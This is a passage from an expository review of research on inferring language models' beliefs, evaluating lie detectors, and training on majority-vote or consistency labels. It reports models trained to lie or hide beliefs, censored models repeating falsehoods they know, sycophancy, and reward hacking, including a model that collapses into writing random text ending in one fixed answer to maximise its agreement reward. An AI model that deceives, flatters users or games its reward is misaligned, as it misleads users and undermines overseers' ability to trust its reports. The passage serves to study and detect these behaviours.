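Repeated sampling also protects lie labels from random variation. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) compared models' neutral answers with their answers under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels, about a quarter changed. Many of the original labels for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, had probably come from answers that changed at random.

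Suppose a model gives one answer with a probability of 0.8 and another with a probability of 0.2, with or without pressure. A single neutral answer and a single pressured answer will differ 32 per cent of the time, and each difference will look like a lie. If the researcher first requires five matching neutral answers, only about a third of such questions qualify, and the pressured answer differs on a fifth of those. The share of all such questions wrongly labelled as lies falls from 32 to 7 per cent.

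### Does the belief survive a change of prompt?

Sampling more answers under the neutral prompt gives a better estimate of how the model answers that prompt. Labelling an answer a lie also assumes that the model holds the same belief under the prompt that produced that answer. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this assumption can fail, because a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's do.

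In one experiment, Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini then called itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, a researcher who compared "I am Qwen" with Gemini's neutral answer would mislabel a sincere mistake as a lie.

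MASK's prompts may have the opposite problem, which is that the model treats them as role-play. In one, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which its character snapped to attention and assured the president that all was well. An author who writes such a scene is not lying to the reader. When told to stop role-playing, the model nearly always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

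Smith and colleagues accept that consistent answers to reworded questions are often enough to establish what a model believes. This method is least reliable when the model is keeping up a lie, because it may also lie in response to follow-up questions. The researcher then has to infer the belief from other contexts, which again raises doubt about whether the model holds the same belief in this one.

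In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe three kinds of evidence that could help show what a model believes. Behavioural evidence includes what the model says, what it writes in its reasoning and what it does when a belief matters to a task. Internal evidence comes from the model's activations, but is hard to make reliable. The third kind is evidence of how the model acquired the belief, for example from training documents that state it. They consider no single kind sufficient. They also point out a circularity, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection.

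Their experiments show how a task can reveal a belief that direct questions miss. They trained models to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, such a model answers that it has no information, so a researcher who repeated the question would record no belief. But when a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. Models trained to assume one gender or the other acted on that assumption in 60 per cent of new situations of this kind when built on one base model, and in 78 per cent when built on a newer one.

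Cooney and colleagues then tested lie detectors on 13 models with hidden behaviours, including these. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers labelled honest. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
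| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A judge model that could read the reasoning did better on the trained models, scoring 0.82. This comparison favours the judge because the researchers kept only the lies where the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

### Models that repeat what they know to be false

A model can have an incentive to lie even when the question is neutral, because training can create one. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models from Chinese developers that avoid or misstate facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong. In a prompt with no character to play and no pressure, Qwen3 32B was asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur culture. It replied that the government had always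 protected Uyghur traditions.

The researchers asked 90 such questions ten times each at a temperature of 1 and compared the responses with more than 1,500 facts. They counted a fact as known if the ten responses stated it more often than they contradicted it, which is close to a majority vote. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of their two main models, 26 per cent of the facts counted as known. The figure rose to 73 per cent after they trained the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored subjects. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must already have stored them.

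Repeated sampling would misclassify these models' answers. MASK's procedure would record a consistent falsehood as a sincere but inaccurate belief, and von Klinski and colleagues' filter would discard the question as one the model gets wrong. A strict agreement threshold would exclude some of these falsehoods, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, but they do not report how often all ten responses made the same false claim.

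It is less clear that the model "really" believes the hidden facts. One of the best techniques for revealing them had the model continue a transcript in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. This could itself be role-play, and Smith and colleagues' doubts about characters apply to honest characters too. The experiment shows that the model has the information, but whether the censored or the uncensored answer counts as its belief depends partly on how belief is defined.

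The researchers also tried a check that takes little compute. They showed a censored model its own response as if another model had written it, and the model judged the response's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether it had said anything inaccurate was useless, since it said yes more often after truthful responses than after false ones. Hopkins and colleagues also found that models detected lies better when the question was about another AI.

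### Knowledge that rarely reaches the answer

A model can also fail to say what it knows when nobody has trained it to hide anything. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They then measured knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one:

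K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

For every model and type of question, K was higher when calculated with a probe that reads the model's activations than with scores based on its token probabilities. The probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best K from those scores. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. The full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples. Yet the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all four wrong answers. Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and K was 8/8 for the probe and 3/8 for the token probabilities. In a set of nine samples, at least six would be "BMW"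 about 85 per cent of the time, and the PINOSE rule would then label that answer true.

On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9 per cent of all questions. Drawing more samples would be very unlikely to produce these answers.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have memorised the answers. However, they tested only small models and one wording of each question, and recognising a right answer in a list is easier than recalling it. Smith and colleagues treat a belief as whatever best predicts an agent's behaviour. On that view, Gemma believes that BMW makes the B58, because that is what it tells people. "Volvo Buses" would be knowledge that the model stores but does not use when it answers, so repeated sampling would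 correctly identify the model's belief without detecting this knowledge.

### Models that contradict themselves

Sampled answers from a censored model can agree on a false claim even when the model has learned the truth. Answers from some fine-tuned models contradict each other even on simple matters. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked each of 29 models 175 questions, 20 times per question. They chose short questions with one clear reading and either high stakes or an obvious good answer, so that ambiguity or indifference would be unlikely to explain a contradiction. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time.

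The 16 GPT and Claude models that had no extra training rarely contradicted themselves. Their average entropy was 0.06 nats, equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions per question, and each model took a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code had an entropy of 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 positions. When asked "Who are you?", it gave five incompatible accounts of itself, whereas ordinary GPT-4.1 gave the same account every time.

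The insecure-code model also failed to keep to one position on any of 20 short, mostly factual questions, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice. The models without extra training each kept to one position on at least 17. Lost ability may partly explain the difference, because the insecure-code model's score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems fell from 94 to 78 per cent. But other fine-tuned versions kept their arithmetic scores and still contradicted themselves more than GPT-4.1 did.

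Such a model may still know the fact even if its sampled answers often disagree. Suppose fine-tuning has left a model with two characters, each of which always gives its own answer, and each response comes from one of them at random. Five samples will rarely all match, even though each character is consistent. The experiment cannot distinguish this model from one that has lost any stable view. In both cases, a researcher has no single default belief to record, and a contradiction between two prompts is poor evidence of a lie.

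This instability seems to come from narrow training data. Graham and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models that gave politically slanted answers about economics. When they mixed an equal amount of harmless data into the training, the models' consistency returned to GPT-4.1's level. The test uses questions on which developers have usually trained models to give clear answers, so a good score does not guarantee consistency on harder subjects.

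### Why neutral answers are still the best starting point

For a model with no reason to deceive, consistent answers to neutral questions are the most direct behavioural evidence of belief available. Other ways of identifying a model's beliefs usually depend on such answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, because they assumed it knew those answers. Cooney and colleagues built their "Did you lie?" probe from questions that the model got right under a neutral wording. The censored models occasionally gave truthful answers, from which Casademunt and colleagues first inferred that the models knew the facts.

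Agreement is a poorer measure of how firmly a model holds a belief, because training that rewards guessing can make a model repeat an answer it is unsure of. Asking related questions like those in MASK can help, because a model that is guessing is less likely to answer them consistently.

Inferring belief from agreement still needs less support than inferring truth, because the model doesn't have to be right. Developers are unlikely to have trained a model to conceal when the Forth Bridge opened. If the model answers 1889 five times, and again when the question is reworded, it very probably believes that answer, although the bridge opened in 1890.

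## What do wrong labels do to the models and tests that use them?

The harm from a wrong label depends on how researchers use the dataset. In a test, wrong labels can make a good detector look worse than it is or a bad one look better. In training, they can teach a model the error, although in some experiments they made almost no difference.

### Scoring a detector against wrong labels

Suppose that 10 per cent of a dataset's true-or-false labels are wrong at random, and that a detector of false answers is 95 per cent accurate. The detector matches a label when both are right (0.95 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.1), so it scores 86 per cent. More generally, if a is the detector's accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels,

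score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Random label errors pull every score towards 50 per cent, but the better of two detectors still scores higher. A researcher who has estimated the label error rate e from a hand audit can also recover the true accuracy, which is (score − e)/(1 − 2e). In this example, that gives (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8, or 95 per cent.

This correction fails if the detector makes the same mistakes as the labels. Self-consistency labels record which answers a model repeats, and a detector may detect repetition instead of truth. The table compares four hypothetical detectors on a set of answers where repetition matches truth 90 per cent of the time.

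| Detector | Accuracy against ground truth | Score with random label errors | Score with labels based on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects truth perfectly | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Detects truth 95% of the time | 95% | 86% | 86% |
| Detects repetition perfectly | 90% | 82% | 100% |
| Detects repetition 95% of the time | 86% | 79% | 95% |

Random label errors leave the detectors ranked in their true order, but when labels are based on repetition, both repetition detectors score higher than a perfect detector of truth. In the extreme case, a detector of the model's confidence gets a perfect score and is mistaken for a detector of truth. Testing on more questions will not reveal the mistake if the new labels come from the same source. Zhang and colleagues trained their PINOSE probe on agreement labels but avoided this problem by testing it on answers marked by humans.

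A hand check has to include answers on which the detector and the label agree. Checking only the disagreements would save effort, but it could not identify a perfect repetition detector, which never disagrees with the labels.

The same problem affects tests of question-answering models. If 10 per cent of the agreed answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90 per cent, while the model that supplied the key scores nearly 100. Other models also gain if they make the same mistakes, as the GPT and Claude models in Ding's study sometimes did.

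### Training on the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a test's questions without the answer key. The model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training on 32 of the 64 answers then makes the rewarded ones more likely. When the question comes up again, the updated model generates new answers, so the label can change.

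After training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one attempt per question rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, from 35.6 to 68.1 on AMC (another mathematics competition) and from 46.7 to 83.4 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. On GPQA Diamond's science questions it fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7. A smaller Qwen model learned more than its original majority answers could have taught it. Its single attempts on AMC after training were more than 20 points more accurate than its majority vote had been before training.

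Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller model's responses to MATH-500's easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and it did worse on these problems than on those of medium difficulty. After training, its responses to the easiest problems averaged 624 tokens. Training probably taught it to finish with a clear answer as well as to reason better.

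Zuo and colleagues also explain how a model can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were right, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. Suppose the true answer is 116 and the majority answer is 34. An attempt that gives 51 earns 0 with either label. Only attempts that give 34 or 116 get the wrong reward. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most common answers made up 16.6 per cent of all attempts. If every question counts equally, about 87 per cent of the rewards were right even on questions with wrong labels.

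Even with 92 per cent of rewards correct, training can still raise the probability of a false answer. Most of the correct rewards are zeros, and on a question with a wrong label, every attempt that earns a 1 is wrong. The rewards also become less accurate as the model's attempts converge, and once all the attempts give the same answer, the rewards are no more accurate than the labels.

### How rewarded agreement collapses

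Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* but trained for longer and on much larger sets of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets and tested it on separate competition problems. With two of these training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with the true answers.

On the third and hardest collection, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Its peak was about 75 per cent of the final accuracy achieved by training with true answers. Training on one of the easier collections for more than two passes caused a similar collapse.

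As accuracy fell, the reward jumped towards its maximum. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This strategy maximises a reward for agreement. If 70 per cent of a model's attempts give the majority answer, the average reward is 0.7, whether or not that answer is right. If the model answers "18" to every problem, the average reward is 1.

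The model did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It soon settled on one answer to each problem. When all attempts at a problem earn the same reward, none is better than average, so training has nothing left to reinforce. A large collection keeps supplying new problems on which the model disagrees with itself, and giving the same answer to every problem removes all that disagreement at once.

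*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) likewise found that rewards derived from a model's own outputs can scale only so far, but that they are still useful for training on small test sets. The paper proposes using the step at which a model collapses to gauge how well reinforcement learning would work on it.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to notice than a model answering "18" to everything, in which a false majority on one question grows with training. Training rewards the popular wrong answer and not the correct attempts, so the wrong answer is more common in the next vote. If it starts with half of the attempts and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.5, its share rises to 60 per cent after one round and 88 per cent after five. A true majority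 grows in the same way, which is why the method works when the model is usually right.

Liao and colleagues break this loop by adding evidence from outside the vote. A second model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the output matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes. For one model, five votes worked best. Suppose five solutions give a wrong answer and three give the right one. If the programs confirm only two of the right solutions, and each of those counts as five votes, the right answer wins 11 to 5 instead of losing 5 to 3.

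The extra votes beat the plain majority in all 15 comparisons across five small models and three sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had the largest relative gain, rising from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent on AIME 2024 with a separate checking model, but it reached only 16.7 per cent when it checked its own answers. For two other models, self-checking gave nearly the full gain. The checks were only about 73 to 75 per cent accurate, so they worked better as extra votes than as a strict filter.

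On logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, majority rewards lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent. When a logic solver checked the solutions, accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent.

### Errors that more samples cannot remove

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in a majority label. The answer that the model is most likely to give may be wrong, which they call population-majority bias. Or a limited number of samples may happen to favour a different answer, which they call finite-rollout variation. For a question with two possible answers, the chance of a wrong label is

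U = B + (1 − 2B)V

B is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the chance that the majority answer among the samples differs from the most likely answer. If V is 0.12, the label is wrong 12 per cent of the time when B is 0 and 88 per cent of the time when B is 1. Drawing more samples reduces V towards 0 but does not change B.

They then show how these errors carry over to a model trained on the labels. With high probability, and with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

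true loss ≤ loss measured on the labels + α + e^(−2mγ²) + G

Here α is the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong, m is the number of samples per question, and γ is the smallest gap between the model's chance of being right and one half. G shrinks as training data is added. If γ is 0.1, the third term falls from 0.52 with 33 samples to 0.006 with 257. But if α is 0.2, α stays at 0.2 however many samples or questions the builder adds. The formula gives an upper limit, so a trained model can do better.

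Wang and colleagues also ran test-time reinforcement learning on five small models with six question sets. They reported each model's accuracy at the end of training rather than its peak, because someone without an answer key could not know when to stop training. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the worst fall, from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.

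A small set of questions does not always prevent collapse. Two of the three collapses happened on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The models that collapsed there had started with 0.8 and 0.3 per cent accuracy, so their majority answers were almost never right.

Their own method makes smaller updates when the winning answer has only a narrow lead. It matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of the 30 combinations, but it collapsed on AIME 2025 with the same two models. It addresses only sampling error, because it can't distinguish a large majority for a wrong answer from one for the right answer.

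A higher score after training is also weak evidence that the labels were right. Wang and colleagues cite work in which models improved even with spurious rewards, and warnings in other work that models may have memorised test questions.

### When wrong labels did little harm

*MILES* tested whether removing wrong labels helps. GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed on 17 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and the agreed answer was right for 13 of those 17. The system reached 60.3 per cent accuracy when trained on all 17 problems and 60.0 per cent when trained on only the 13 with correct answers, a difference well within the margin of error.

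The comparison involved only four wrong labels, and they could do little harm. This method never changes the language model. It uses the labels to train small classifiers that choose which stored instruction to apply at each step of a solution, and a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain useful steps. Raters who did not know which answers were right scored the steps for correctness from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.40 for confidently wrong solutions and 1.85 for confidently right ones. A model trained directly on the wrong final answers does not have this protection.

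In one experiment, majority labels worked better than true ones. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to judge which of two answers to a question about an image is better. For questions with short answers, they sampled 16 answers and kept the question if at least five were identical. They labeled the majority answer as better and a different sampled answer, chosen at random, as worse. For comparison, they built pairs in which the preferred answer matched the dataset's answer key.

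Training on the majority pairs gave results that averaged 8.6 per cent better on visual reasoning and 9.5 per cent better on visual question answering. Part of this advantage came from having more data, because the judge trained only on pairs for which it picked the preferred answer in both orders, and more of the majority pairs passed this test. When Lin and colleagues cut the majority set to the same size, its advantage shrank but did not disappear. They suggest that a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's style, so a correct label does not guarantee good reasoning to learn from.

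The way Lin and colleagues built the pairs also limits the harm from a wrong majority answer. When the majority answer is wrong, the random alternative is usually wrong too, and preferring one wrong answer to another teaches the judge little that is false. The judge learns to prefer a wrong answer to a right one only when the alternative is right. They do not report how many of the majority answers were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how many wrong labels the judge can tolerate.

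### Why the results differ

Keeping labels fixed during training can make it more stable. Shafayat and colleagues repeated their experiment with majority answers that the original model had produced before training. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as with continually updated labels. The fixed labels contain the same initial errors, but those errors cannot spread. The model also gains little by answering "18" to everything, because that answer earns a reward only on problems whose fixed label is 18. Zuo and colleagues see an advantage in updating the labels because a better model should produce better ones, but updating brought little benefit in Shafayat and colleagues' comparison.

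Training on a question-answer dataset should not cause this kind of collapse if the builder labels it only once, because the labels stay fixed. The risk returns if the builder uses the trained model to label the next version. The builder can then use a few questions with known answers to detect a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding out 1 per cent of DAPO with its true answers was enough for them to judge when to stop training.

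Hard questions make both kinds of training riskier because more of the majority answers are wrong. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Shafayat and colleagues greatly delayed the collapse on DAPO by keeping only the easiest third of the problems. They could find these without an answer key by choosing the problems whose sampled answers agreed most.

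Whether errors are random or systematic matters as much as how many there are. Suppose a builder trains a model on the opening years of 1,000 bridges, and 100 are wrong. If the errors are random, the model can reproduce them only by memorising each one. If all 100 give the year construction began, the model can learn to give that year for bridges outside the dataset too. Similarly, a probe trained on agreement labels can learn to detect repetition.

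Some newer methods try to improve on the majority vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only if it passes a strict agreement test, and using other answers as examples of what to avoid. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that choosing a single winner discards information about the other answers, one of which may be right. Such changes can help when the vote is close, but there is little other information to recover when nearly every sample gives the same wrong answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training methods by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), warns that the less feedback relies on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it becomes to correlated errors and to exploitation by the model.

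### Faults that a model repeats

Training on a model's own consistent outputs can also strengthen bad behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven ways of making a model more consistent. One keeps the most confident of three responses, another keeps a response only if it agrees with the model's response in a different format, and a third has the model revise its own draft. None is a plain majority vote, but like majority voting, most turn the model's outputs into training labels without checking whether they are correct.

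The researchers trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to each have one of four faults. They then applied each consistency method to the faulty models and measured whether the fault became more or less common. The full experiment took 602 training runs.

| Fault | What the faulty model does | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Behaves harmfully in many areas after narrow training, such as on risky financial advice | 72% |
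| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how its work is graded | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | Relies on a misleading pattern in its training data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Confirms a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem | 25% |

The proposed explanation is that consistency training strengthens stable behaviour and weakens behaviour that varies. The sycophantic models nearly always followed the same template of approval and praise, whereas the reward-hacking models tried many tricks. Training a model on its own outputs reinforces a fault that is already its usual response.

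In a control experiment, some models trained on a single greedy response to each prompt, with no selection for consistency. This reduced reward hacking in 70 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in 80 per cent, so those improvements did not require selection. Training on greedy responses left sycophancy almost unchanged, whereas having models revise their own drafts raised it by 7.8 percentage points. The rise therefore seems to come from selecting or revising responses. This is the more worrying result for dataset builders, because keeping only answers on which samples agree is also a form of selection.

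The effect may be much weaker in models already tuned to follow instructions. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base Llama models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. The researchers had also deliberately trained the faults into the models, and faults that arise on their own may behave differently.

As a side effect, consistency training made the faulty models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which measures this compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score went up in 489 of 494 runs. The paper recommends testing a model's safety again after this kind of training, even if it passed beforehand.
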